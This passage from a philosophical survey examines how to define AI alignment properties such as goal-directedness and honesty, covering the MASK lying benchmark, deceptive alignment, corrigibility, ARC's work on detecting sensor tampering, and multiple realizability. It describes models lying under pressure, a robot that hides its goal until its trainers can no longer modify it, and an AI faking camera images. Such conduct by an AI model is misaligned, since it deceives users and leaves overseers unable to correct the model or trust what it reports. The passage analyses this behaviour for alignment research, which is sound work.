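They interpret the score as the amount of evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal rather than acting at random, so it depends on how hard the goal is to reach by accident. In one experiment, a simulated agent crossed a windy grid to reach a target while avoiding a cliff. When the experimenters enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, the best possible agent scored lower because the target was easier to reach.

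The score also depends on which outcomes the investigator chooses. Any agent that acts predictably is maximally directed towards its own actions, so it is pointless to measure how strongly a language model aims at the text it writes. To apply the measure to deception, an investigator would have to choose an effect of the text, such as what a reader comes to believe.

### Honesty under pressure

Honesty seems harder to capture by behaviour, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, and beliefs are supposed to be internal. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by treating a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing is pressuring it to answer otherwise. A lie is then a statement that contradicts this answer and that the model intends someone to accept.

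Their benchmark has 1,500 examples, 500 of which they keep private so that developers cannot train on them. Each concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. A prompt might cast the model as the zoo's publicist and ask it to reassure a customer who has paid to see one. The testers record what the model claims. Separately, they ask it the plain question three times without the role, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two related questions to check consistency. A second language model classifies which version of the proposition each answer supports, and an ordinary program compares the results. If the model's claim contradicts the belief shown by its neutral answers, it has lied. If those answers are inconsistent, it has no belief to contradict. The truth of the proposition affects only a separate accuracy score, so a model that believed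 the zoo had mammoths could say so without lying.

Lying was common among ten leading models in early 2025, with rates from 26.6% of examples for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for xAI's Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), which is good evidence that the two scores measure different things. Ren and colleagues also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether it had lied, and its replies agreed with the benchmark in 83.6% of the cases they compared.

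Scores have since improved greatly, but not steadily. The top model on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses the private questions, avoids lying in about 96% of cases. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial guide to Anthropic's documentation from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.3%. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, from August 2026, reports a dishonesty rate of 1.90%, up from 0.67% for Grok 4.5. Neither figure is comparable with Grok 2's 63%, because xAI used a corrected version of the benchmark that does not count obvious role-play as lying. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors and more often follows instructions to lie.

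xAI's correction is reasonable, since an actor who delivers a false line is not lying, but it exposes a gap in the test. The definition of lying includes an intention to be believed, and the benchmark does not check for one. Its writers tried to choose situations in which a false answer could plausibly deceive somebody, and graders now have to judge from the text whether a model was only playing a part.

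Evasive answers also complicate the usual score, which is the share of examples without a lie. A model that evaded every question would score 100%. Scale Labs puts the share of answers that are evasive or reveal no stable belief at roughly 25–35%. In an online discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, a reader suggested counting only honest answers and lies. A model that is honest in 45 cases out of 100, lies in 15 and evades 40 would then score 75% instead of 85%. One of the benchmark's creators preferred to count evasions, but thought both measures were valid and said that a similar alternative had not changed the overall results.

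A more basic worry is that the benchmark would record a model as mistaken but honest if it told the same lie with and without pressure. A behaviourist can reply by examining more of the model's behaviour. Ren and colleagues point out that a model which believes Paris is the capital of France will also use that fact when someone asks for directions to the capital. Similarly, if a model tells everyone that a bridge is sound but routes its own delivery vans around it, the routing is evidence that it believes the bridge is unsound. If nothing the model did, or would ever do, depended on the bridge being unsound, a behaviourist would deny that it knew the bridge was unsound.

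### No cheese, and a blocked nose

Rajcic and Søgaard imagine the mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. Every route is then equally good for obtaining cheese, so a mouse wandering at random does as well as one trying to find it. They conclude that the behavioural definition is too permissive, because it seems to make any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that an agent scores zero for any utility its decisions cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in this grid, so all mice are rated equally goal-directed. That is true, but it is a weak objection to a measure of evidence. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness, and one could test whether the mouse is after cheese by putting some in the grid.

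Rajcic and Søgaard also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. They think that whether the proof covers this case depends on how one models it. The formula gives a score of zero when both turns have the same value, because every *β* then predicts that the mouse is equally likely to turn either way. But the score can change if the modeller assigns a higher value to falling in sooner than to falling in later, so Rajcic and Søgaard are right that it depends on the modeller as well as the mouse.

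Capability is a more serious problem. Suppose one mouse has a blocked nose, so that it locates the cheese correctly only 80% of the time, but always goes where its nose points. Another has a perfect nose and follows it 80% of the time. Both score 0.28 bits, although the first is doing its best and the second is not. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by dividing what an agent achieves by what it could have achieved, both measured from the random baseline:

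goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use of capabilities − random).

With the same utilities as before, both mice average 0.6 and a random mouse averages 0. The mouse with the blocked nose could have averaged at most 0.6, so it scores 0.6/0.6 = 1. The other could have averaged 1, so it scores 0.6.

Everitt and colleagues estimate what a language model could have achieved on a task by testing it on the parts separately. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, using a measuring tool that is accurate only to about 10% but that it can use as often as it likes. In a separate test, it only has to estimate the height of one block. The researchers use its errors in that test to simulate the tower it would have built if it had measured as carefully in the main task. All eight models took fewer measurements per block in the main task than in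 the separate test. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. Most of the models, which date from spring 2025 or earlier, fell short of full goal-directedness. They ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which is some reason to think that the goal-directedness score reflects a stable trait.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this correction could in theory handle their odd cases. When there is no cheese, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, so it gives no score, which is arguably the right result.

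The correction has a weakness because it also infers capability from behaviour. Everitt and colleagues assume that models use their capabilities more fully on small tasks than on large ones, so a model that held back equally on both would look incapable but fully committed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses probes on an agent's activations to read its picture of its surroundings and its planned moves, and then asks whether its actions make sense given that picture. An agent that walks into a wall may be pursuing its goal with a mistaken picture of its surroundings. This method may be an improvement, but it is no longer purely behavioural.

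Everitt and colleagues measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions, but goals that nobody gave the model are more worrying for alignment.

### Which goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard ask what a mouse wants when it clearly wants something. It could want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It could want cheese now, or want to secure some for later. In general, an investigator has to distinguish a goal described by a list of conditions from the same goal with one more condition added, and there is always another condition to add.

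Observing more behaviour can settle any one of these questions, but each pair of candidate goals needs its own test. If the experimenter swaps the cheese for a different piece and the mouse carries on, the mouse was not after that particular piece. The wrong candidate can easily score higher, as it did in the windy grid. When the target covered several squares, the best agent headed for the nearest ones. The experimenters had computed its behaviour from the whole target, but a utility function that rewarded only the nearest squares gave the agent a higher score.

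Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because any such measure describes how well somebody's model fits a system. Dennett could accept much of this, since he allowed that different interpretations of a system might predict it equally well. A safety team would find it harder to accept, because the goals "keep users safe" and "keep users from reporting harm" may both fit the system's behaviour in every test so far.

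Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that observing everything an agent would do, and preferring the simplest explanation, would not be enough to determine what it wants. They treat an agent as a reward function *R*, which represents what it wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into actions. Observers see only the resulting policy *π* = *p*(*R*), and many pairs of planner and reward function produce the same policy. For example, a mouse that always runs to cheese might like cheese and have a good planner. It might hate cheese and have a planner that always chooses the worst action by the mouse's own standards. Or it might want nothing and have a planner that sends it to the cheese regardless.

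Preferring simpler pairs does not rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description. For any pair that fits, running the planner on the reward gives the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into a pair in which the agent wants nothing and just follows that policy. This pair is therefore always close to the simplest available. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back gives the perverse planner, and adds almost nothing to the length.

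A sensible account of a human, by contrast, must specify what the person wants and exactly how their biases distort their choices, including how much an irrelevant number changes what they will pay for chocolate or wine. Armstrong and Mindermann expect this to take a longer program, but their argument for this is informal. All of this assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any chosen pair short.

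They conclude that people who agree about one another's wants must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what agents tend to want and how rational they are. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. The intentional stance contains one, because it starts by assuming that the system is fairly rational. MacDermott and colleagues need one as well. A mouse that turns away from the cheese 80% of the time still scores 0.28 bits on their measure for the goal of reaching it. They mention that one could make the score negative whenever an agent does worse than chance, which amounts to assuming that agents generally want what they tend to achieve.

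A strict behaviourist can reply that the choice between these pairs does not matter, because if two pairs lead to the same action in every possible situation, a system described by either is equally safe. This seems right only for a system that nobody will change or try to help. An assistant that took the mouse to be a cheese-lover would bring it cheese, while one that took it to be a cheese-hater that plans perversely would take the cheese away. And if somebody improved the mouse's planning, a cheese-lover would still run towards the cheese, but a cheese-hater would start to run away from it. Developers often improve their systems, and a complete record of what the present version would do does not determine what an improved version with the same goals would do.

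### What no finite test covers

Behavioural tests only sample a system's possible inputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 10<sup>94</sup> possible twenty-word inputs.

Testers can use random sampling to estimate how often a model lies in ordinary use. If they draw 3,000 conversations at random from those the model will have and find no lies, they can be about 95% confident that it lies in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. For a model that has a million conversations a day, that still allows lies in almost a thousand of them. The estimate also assumes that later conversations resemble the sample. They might not, because a model might lie only when it sees signs that nobody is checking, or might have learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training. MASK instead uses prompts written to make several existing models lie. Such prompts find more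 failures than random sampling does, but finding none does not yield a failure rate.

A behaviourist who defines honesty by observed behaviour alone must call a system honest if it has passed every test so far, even if it will lie tomorrow. Defining honesty by what the system would do in any situation avoids this problem, but then no set of tests can establish that a system is honest. A machine that merely looked up a stored true answer to every possible question would also count as honest under this definition, which many philosophers find hard to accept.

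The full set of dispositions is still the more defensible choice, which is why even a behaviourist may want to look inside a system. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the situations an agent encounters, so two almost identical policies can receive very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the grid. They suggest that working out a network's algorithm might allow researchers to identify its goals in a way that holds up when conditions change, though in 2024 they judged behavioural methods more practical.

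## The view that alignment properties are kinds of algorithm

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) gives the best-known argument that behaviour alone cannot settle whether something thinks. Block imagined programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and store those in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. Each time a questioner types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types the next line. Block thought this machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would reply sensibly to anything typed during the hour and so meet any standard a behaviourist could set for the conversation.

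Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He compared his table-lookup machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man looks brilliant until someone learns his method, even though the moves are the same. Block added that the machine would be equally unintelligent if its table had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no one else's intelligence behind it, because its processing would be equally elementary.

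Suppose the programmers fill the table with the replies of a scrupulously honest aunt. The machine will then mislead nobody, and a behaviourist will call it honest. On the algorithmic view, it is neither honest nor dishonest, because it has no beliefs for its replies to match.

### A table too large to build

A language model has about 10<sup>94</sup> possible twenty-word inputs, so a table with an entry for each would be too large to build. The observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, and each would have to store about a hundred trillion entries to cover just one short message. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) estimates that a table for an hour's conversation, with about fifty exchanges, would have around 10<sup>17,500</sup> nodes.

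Block answered that a definition has to hold in every logically possible case, so he needs only a coherent description of the lookup-table machine. This is right about definitions, but an engineer may be content with a rule that works for systems that can exist. McDermott reports that Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot read Alan Turing's conversation test in a similar way. On their reading, Turing claimed only that in the actual world, where no such table will ever take the test, a machine that does well in it thinks.

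That is a reasonable retreat, but it gives up the claim that processing is irrelevant. In the actual world, good conversation is evidence of thought partly because no machine of feasible size could keep it up by looking up stored replies, which is a fact about processing. Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without the amount of searching growing exponentially. Block pointed out that this definition places a condition on what happens inside the machine.

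The fact that the table can't be built matters more to anyone who hopes to use the table to define honesty, because excluding it rules out no system that could be built. Block claimed only that intelligent behaviour must not come from a certain kind of processing. He doubted that any one kind of processing lies behind all intelligent behaviour, and he thought it chauvinist to deny intelligence to Martians whose minds worked on other principles. Someone who wants to define honesty as a kind of algorithm still has to specify which kind.

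McDermott questions whether the table is as unintelligent as it seems. If scientists one day write a program that models a human mind, another program could automatically convert it into a table of its replies. McDermott argues that we should then credit the table with whatever mental states we credited to the original. Small tables of this sort exist in chess. For positions with seven or fewer pieces, computers have done the looking ahead in advance by working backwards from every checkmate and storing the results. A program can use these results to play the positions perfectly without looking ahead during the game.

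However, the conversion loses something that matters for alignment, which is the ability to correct many answers with one small change. Suppose the chess authorities decide that stalemate, now a draw, counts as a win. A programmer could change a line or two in a program that looks ahead, but would have to recompute the whole table. Similarly, correcting one false belief in an honest program changes every answer that depends on it, whereas in a table of its answers someone would have to find and rewrite each affected entry. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, a paper about consciousness, Ma and Kanai (2026) use the effects of internal changes in much the same way to distinguish systems that behave alike. They exclude lookup tables because a table has no set of variables that constrain one another.

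### Optimisers and bottle caps

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the usual starting point in alignment research for an algorithmic definition of goals. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its human designer did all the searching.

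Training searches for weights that score well, and it may produce a network that also searches. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser and the objective it uses in its search its mesa-objective. They distinguish this from its behavioural objective, which is the one a perfect observer would infer from its behaviour. Any system has a behavioural objective, even a bottle cap, though that objective may be only to behave as the system does, but only a system that searches has a mesa-objective. The mesa-objective need not match the objective that the developers trained for.

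Hubinger and colleagues expect that a mesa-optimiser with enough varied training will come to contain information about the training objective, and they describe three ways this could happen. The network's own objective might become the training objective. It might instead become a pointer to the training objective, such as "whatever my trainers are scoring". Or the network might keep some other objective and use this information to score well and so avoid modification. The last case is deceptive alignment, which can look the same as the other two during training.

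They illustrate it with a robot on a small grid. The robot runs five times, and its programmers can modify it only after the first run and after the second. They want it to go to corner A, but it wants to reach corner B in as many runs as possible, and it knows how the training works. If it goes to B on the first run, the programmers will make it go to A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, they won't modify it, and it can go to B on the other three. It therefore moves on the first two runs just as a robot that wanted to reach A would.

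A behaviourist can distinguish the two robots by their behaviour on the third run, but by then the programmers can no longer modify them. An algorithmic definition distinguishes them during the second run, when the information is still useful. The choice of definition also affects how developers specify what training should produce. "A robot that goes to A" describes the moves they hope to see but leaves open which of the three kinds of network they want.

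Hubinger made the practical case for such definitions in *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019). A corrigible system lets people correct it or shut it down. He argued that one can verify a behavioural property only by testing every input, but can verify a mechanistic property by inspecting the model. The claim about inspection is optimistic, since it assumes that someone can read the model and knows what to look for.

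Hubinger suggested looking for a planner whose search never considers ways of influencing whether people modify it. He thought such one-way restrictions might be common. For example, an agent that cares about the world will change its model to fit the world, but has no reason to change the world to make its model accurate. But he also saw that a planner with this restriction might devise a policy that lacks it. He was less sure how to define another kind of corrigibility, in which the system respects people's short-term preferences. When the researcher Wei Dai pressed him about it, he replied that there was not yet a definition he would be happy with.

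Xu's *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* gives a broader account of what it is to have a goal. An agent is mechanistically goal-directed if we can separate its workings into a goal and a process that pursues it. The goal should be a fairly compact part of the agent, and the process should work in a broad range of environments. The description should also help us to predict the agent's internal structure, whereas the intentional stance helps us to predict only its behavior.

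Xu explains the difference with two kinds of machine that read strings of symbols and accept or reject them. A deterministic machine has exactly one next state for each symbol, while a nondeterministic one may have several. To accept the strings of 0s and 1s whose tenth symbol from the end is 1, a nondeterministic machine needs 11 states and a deterministic one needs 1,024. Both accept the same strings, so an observer couldn't tell from a machine's answers which kind it is. The observer might well prefer the nondeterministic description because it is so much shorter, but would be wrong about how the machine works inside if it were deterministic. In the same way, a goal might be the shortest description of what an agent does without being part of the agent.

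Far-sighted agents are more dangerous, but Xu leaves far-sightedness out of the definition because a far-sighted agent may differ from a short-sighted one only in a single number that sets how much weight it gives the future. Two agents with almost the same algorithm could therefore pose very different risks. An algorithmic specification of a *safe* goal would have to cover such numbers as well as the algorithm's general form.

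### Two causes of one reading

So far, this section has used algorithms to classify whole systems. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, studies a case in which two mechanisms can operate within the same system. Suppose an AI chooses actions by predicting what cameras will show, and its developers want the cameras to show smiling people. An action could produce that picture by making people happy or by feeding the cameras a convincing fake. If faking the picture is easier, the AI will choose to fake it.

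ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explains how a system's internal workings might help developers detect tampering. The system ordinarily predicts a coherent picture because the world is coherent, but when there is tampering, it predicts one because somebody designed the fake to look coherent. If these are different mechanisms, developers might be able to tell which one produced a given prediction and reject the action if it was the tampering mechanism.

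No one knows whether different mechanisms can always be told apart with a reasonable amount of computation. ARC's hardest example comes from number theory. If *n* is prime, then dividing *a<sup>n</sup>* by *n* leaves a remainder of *a*, for every *a* smaller than *n*. Fermat's test checks this for a few random values of *a*. Composite numbers nearly always fail, but the rare Carmichael numbers pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. Someone who used the test as a definition of "prime", and then searched for a number with some further property that few primes have, could easily end up with a Carmichael number, which is the equivalent of a fake picture in this example.

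A better test separates the two cases. If *n* is prime, 1 and *n* − 1 are the only positive numbers below *n* whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*. Dividing 2<sup>140</sup> by 561 leaves a remainder of 67, and 67<sup>2</sup> = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, so 561 is not prime. But mathematicians had Fermat's test long before they found better ones in the 1970s, and it isn't obvious from Fermat's test how to improve it. Similarly, training might produce a predictor without producing any way to tell its mechanisms apart.

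ARC knew of no case in which two clearly distinct mechanisms give the same result and no known efficient method can tell them apart. Even so, the piece puts the chance at only about 20% that some precise version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. If no such version is true, the algorithmic definition could still be correct, but developers might be unable to apply it where they most need it. Understanding the predictor better would not help them if no efficient procedure for telling the mechanisms apart exists.

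In that situation the predictor would in some sense not know whether the people were really smiling or the cameras only showed them smiling, so it could not answer honestly even if it were built to. ARC wants to prevent the disaster whether or not anyone calls it a failure of alignment. An honest system is only a partial solution, because honesty helps only with what the system knows.

### Defining honesty by what beliefs do

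Honesty is harder to define algorithmically than search, because the definition seems to need the word "belief", and beliefs are no easier to find in a network than honesty is. David Lewis developed a method that avoids the word, based on an idea of the philosopher Frank Ramsey. One writes down what typically causes beliefs and what beliefs typically cause, replaces each term for a belief with a variable, and says that some states fit the description. Block observes in *Troubles with Functionalism* that functionalists treat words for mental states quite differently from words for inputs and outputs. The definition eliminates the mental words but still describes the inputs and outputs in plain terms.

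Applied to honesty, the method gives something like this. A system is honest about the questions *p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p<sub>n</sub>* if it has possible states *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x<sub>n</sub>* such that, for each *i*:

1. evidence for *p<sub>i</sub>* tends to put the system into *x<sub>i</sub>*, and evidence against *p<sub>i</sub>* tends to take it out again;
2. while it is in *x<sub>i</sub>*, the system acts in ways that would serve its goals if *p<sub>i</sub>* were true;
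3. if the system asserts *p<sub>i</sub>*, it does so because it is in *x<sub>i</sub>*, whatever its audience wants to hear.

A full version would also replace "goals" with variables. A system that declines to answer passes, as it should under the narrow definition of honesty. A system may also estimate what its audience wants and use the estimate to choose its tone, as long as the estimate does not affect which facts it asserts.

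Imagine three programs that send out delivery vans and answer customers' questions about whether a bridge is open. The first keeps one record of the bridge's condition and uses it for both jobs. The second keeps two records, one for the vans and one for the customers, and updates both from the same inspection reports. The third keeps one record, but before answering it calculates whether lying would be profitable. The result is always no, because the program assumes an enormous fine for lying, and nothing anyone tells it can change that assumption. All three programs give the same answers and choose the same routes.

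If an engineer changes the van-routing record from "open" to "closed", the first program diverts the vans and tells customers that the bridge is closed. The second program diverts the vans but still tells customers that the bridge is open. It fails the third condition, even if its two records always agree in normal use, because its answers don't depend on the record that guides its actions.

The third program passes this test. It also gives the same answer if the engineer changes only its estimate of what customers want to hear, because the fine outweighs everything else. But if the engineer sets the assumed fine to zero, the program tells customers what they want to hear. So "whatever its audience wants to hear" is too weak. The condition has to hold under changes to anything the system assumes about its audience, including the consequences of lying. A behaviourist could detect the third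 program's dependence on the fine only if some input could change the assumed fine, and this program accepts no such input. Later training might change that assumption.

The specification is algorithmic because it separates programs that compute the same function. It is also multiply realizable, since the record could be a card in a drawer, an entry in a database or a pattern across thousands of units in a network. The steps can vary too. One honest program might rely on the latest inspection, while another weights every report by its reliability. Like "comparison sort", the specification covers a family of algorithms without fixing how they are physically implemented.

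This account of honesty needs some limit on what counts as a state. Block also described a version of his machine that stores its conversations as a branching tree and is always at some place in it. Without a limit, *x<sub>i</sub>* could be defined as being at any of the many places where the conversation so far supports *p<sub>i</sub>*. Evidence would move the machine into that scattered set, the right assertions would follow, and the lookup table would count as honest. One way to exclude this definition is to require that a single operation can switch *x<sub>i</sub>* on or off without changing the other states. The engineer can do this to a record about a bridge. In the table, only the current place changes, so the engineer would need a different jump from every place in the tree. Whether language models contain anything that fills such a role is an empirical question.

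### Steering without searching

The main objection to the algorithmic view is that its definitions are too narrow. Hubinger and colleagues require a search and an explicit objective, but *Malign Generalization without Internal Search* argues that a system can competently pursue the wrong thing with neither. In one example, a network learns to land a simulated spacecraft on pads that are always red. It learns rules for firing the thrusters according to where the red ground is, and applies whichever rule fits. If the pads later turn blue and some of the rocks are red, it will land on the red rocks just as skilfully. It never scores or compares possible landings, so under the algorithmic definitions it is not an optimiser and has no mesa-objective that could be wrong.

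Ants came up as a borderline case in the discussion of that argument. An individual ant may not search internally, but the simple habits of many ants together perform a search. In unlucky conditions, the same habits lead the ants to walk in a circle until they die. Humans may be another borderline case. Hubinger and colleagues treat the human brain as an optimiser, but nobody has found a part of it that stores an objective for the rest to maximise. They acknowledge in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective.

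Some researchers therefore prefer the behavioural, or empirical, definition of inner misalignment, which depends only on which outcome a system's competence serves in new conditions. They can already test for this by repainting the landing pads and watching where the spacecraft goes. The definition treats planning and rule-following systems alike, which seems right if both land the spacecraft on the rocks.

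Defenders of mechanistic definitions reply that the empirical definition describes a failure without explaining it, and so gives little help in predicting the next failure. If a wall stood between the spacecraft and the red rocks, the rule-follower would fly into it unless one of its rules covered walls, while a planner would look for a way round. The remedies may differ too. Training with pads of many colours would probably fix the rule-follower, but it might teach a deceptive planner more about what its trainers reward without changing its objective. The empirical definition would also count the robot on the grid as aligned in every test that resembled its first two runs. To design a test that exposed the robot, someone would have to suspect that it was waiting for the modifications to stop, which is already a guess about its algorithm.

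The objection succeeds against defining a goal as explicit search. It is weaker against the algorithmic view itself, because goals, like honesty, can be defined by their causal role. A goal is then a state that steers action across many situations, so that changing it redirects the system in all of them. The spacecraft might have such a goal without searching. If all its rules rely on one shared detector for red ground, an engineer could send it to blue ground in every situation by making that detector respond to blue. If each rule has its own detector, no single change would redirect them all, so the spacecraft has no goal under this definition.

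Under this definition, a spacecraft with separate detectors would not have a goal, even though it would land on the same red rocks. A safety team that looked only for goals would miss it. How much this matters depends on whether a collection of separate mechanisms could reliably achieve complicated goals in varied surroundings, which Xu lists as an open question. If it could not, the systems that most need watching would usually have goals in the algorithmic sense too.

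## The view that details of implementation matter

An algorithmic specification is useful mainly because different machinery can carry out the same algorithm. Several philosophers think this happens less often in minds than Putnam and Fodor supposed, or that it supports weaker conclusions when it does happen. If they are right, a specification that leaves out the machinery may group together systems that have little in common, or omit details that determine what a system does.

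### Hunger in octopuses

When philosophers say that octopuses and humans can both be hungry, they describe hunger loosely, as whatever makes an animal look for food. When they add that the two animals' brains are in different states, they describe the brains in detail. Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, a conference paper they expanded in 1999, argue that this mismatch explains much of the appeal of multiple realizability. Octopuses and humans eat different foods and find them in different ways, so a detailed description would separate their hungers as well as their brains. A loose description of the brains might group them together, as the loose description of hunger does. Bechtel and Mundale would expect mental states and brain states to match if people described both at the same level of detail.

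They point out that neuroscientists already compare brains at a coarse grain. Korbinian Brodmann, whose early twentieth-century map of the human cortex researchers still use, studied 55 species from 11 orders of mammals and gave the same number to areas he thought corresponded. Researchers study vision in macaques to understand it in people. Brain-imaging studies often average results over many people, and the averages would show little if each brain did the task in its own way.

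*Testing Multiple Realizability* objects that similarities between macaque and human brain areas are the wrong sort of evidence, because we should expect areas inherited from a common ancestor to be similar. The relevant evidence would come from traits that evolved separately, which makes Putnam's octopus a better test than a macaque. Carrie Figdor argues that neuroscience supports multiple realization. Some imaging studies find different areas active in different people doing the same task, or in one person doing it twice. Neuroscientists call the ability of different structures to do the same job "degeneracy".

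Bechtel and Mundale limit their conclusion to living things, but their complaint about grain also applies to networks. If someone calls two language models merely "deceptive" but describes their insides by listing billions of weights, the models will count as different realisers whatever they are doing. A fairer comparison would describe the insides about as loosely as the deception. But there is no common scale for the two kinds of description, and a critic who keeps adjusting both can probably get them to match.

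### Corkscrews and reordered neurons

Lawrence Shapiro asked which differences between realisers make them different realisations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* recounts his argument from 2000 that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one are not different realisations, because the two metals do not differ in any way that matters for pulling corks. On his account, a waiter's corkscrew and a winged one are different realisations because they pull corks in different ways. The waiter's levers the cork out with a hinged arm, while the winged one lifts it when someone pushes down two geared arms.

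Shapiro then posed a dilemma like Kim's argument about jade. If two things share most of the properties that matter for a job, they are not really different realisations. If they share few of them, the few laws true of both will be "numbingly dull", such as that mousetraps can be used to catch mice.

Sorting suggests that this is too strong. Bubble sort and merge sort work quite differently, but both compare pairs of items, and a fairly interesting law covers every method that relies on such comparisons. Each comparison has two possible results, so *k* comparisons can distinguish at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> starting orders. A thousand names can start in 1,000 × 999 × … × 1 different orders, so any such method needs at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case. Shapiro could reply that comparing pairs is a relevant property that the two methods share. But then two realisers can share enough to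 support an interesting law and still differ enough to be worth distinguishing, which is all a defender of multiple realizability needs.

Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), set out four criteria. Things of types A and B are multiple realisers of some kind if:

1. one science or model classifies As and Bs as the same kind;
2. another classifies them as different kinds;
3. the features that lead the other science to separate them are among those that lead the first to group them;
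4. the difference between As and Bs is distinct from the ordinary variation within the kind.

Two corkscrews with handles of different colours fail the third criterion, because colour doesn't help make them corkscrews. Handle length does help, but two handles of slightly different lengths fail the fourth, because one waiter's corkscrew can differ from another in the same way. Mechanical and quartz watches pass because, according to Marion Godman's review of the book, they differ in how they store energy and control its release, which are among the features that make them both timekeepers.

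Now take two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons. Suppose a layer has *n* units. Unit *j* multiplies the input *x* by a weight *w<sub>j</sub>*, adds a constant *b<sub>j</sub>*, applies a fixed function *σ*, and passes on the result with weight *a<sub>j</sub>*. The layer's output is

*a*<sub>1</sub>*σ*(*w*<sub>1</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *a<sub>n</sub>σ*(*w<sub>n</sub>x* + *b<sub>n</sub>*).

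If an engineer reorders the units within a layer and keeps each unit's weights with it, only the order of the terms changes, so the total stays the same. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) gives a formula for the number of possible orders, which multiplies together the number of orderings of each layer. A network with a single hidden layer of 100 units has more than 10<sup>157</sup>.

The two networks meet the first criterion, because they compute the same function by the same steps. They might meet the second, if somebody classified networks by their exact lists of weights. But they fail the third, because a unit's place in the list contributes nothing to the output, just as a handle's colour contributes nothing to pulling corks. So by Polger and Shapiro's standard, reordering the units doesn't show that deceptive planning can have different realisers. Anyone who wanted to define deceptive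 planning by weights could ignore the order. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) recommends a similar remedy, which is to work in a space where all the settings that differ only by such changes count as one point.

Bubble sort and merge sort, on the other hand, pass fairly easily, because the way each arranges its comparisons both distinguishes it from the other and sorts the list. But they are different algorithms for the same function rather than different implementations of the same algorithm.

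The criteria leave much to judgement. In 2012 Shapiro and Polger denied that camera eyes and insects' compound eyes were a case of multiple realization, but they accepted this in their book. They still deny that a well-known experiment on ferrets provides another case. Researchers rerouted nerve fibres in young ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The ferrets could see, but not as well as ordinary ferrets, and Polger and Shapiro take this partly as a sign that they did not have quite the same capacity. Godman thinks this is too demanding, since people with better or worse memories are all still remembering. Her objection seems right for honesty too, since two models could both be honest even if one was slightly better at resisting pressure to lie.

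Fang (2018), in *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology*, largely accepts the criteria but argues that many biological cases meet them. So even philosophers who agree on the criteria disagree about how often they are met.

### What a neuron does

Functionalists often imagine replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. This is easy to imagine if a neuron only adds up signals and either fires or doesn't, but Rosa Cao (2022) argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* that neurons do much more. They respond to chemicals that spread through surrounding tissue, including the gas nitric oxide, and they interact with astrocytes, another type of brain cell. They also change with use, and Cao thinks it reasonable to count these internal changes among a neuron's outputs because they affect how it will respond later. A replacement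 would have to do all of this at the right speed.

If a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, then everything that contributes to the role matters, and each further contribution makes the role harder to fill. Cao therefore thinks Putnam's bet on multiple realizability was much less favourable than it seemed. Her point is that other materials may be unable to do what living tissue does, not that living tissue has some special power beyond what it does. Even irrelevant properties may not be free to vary. The brain's greyish-pink colour contributes nothing to what it does, but probably no collection of materials that looks green could do everything a brain does.

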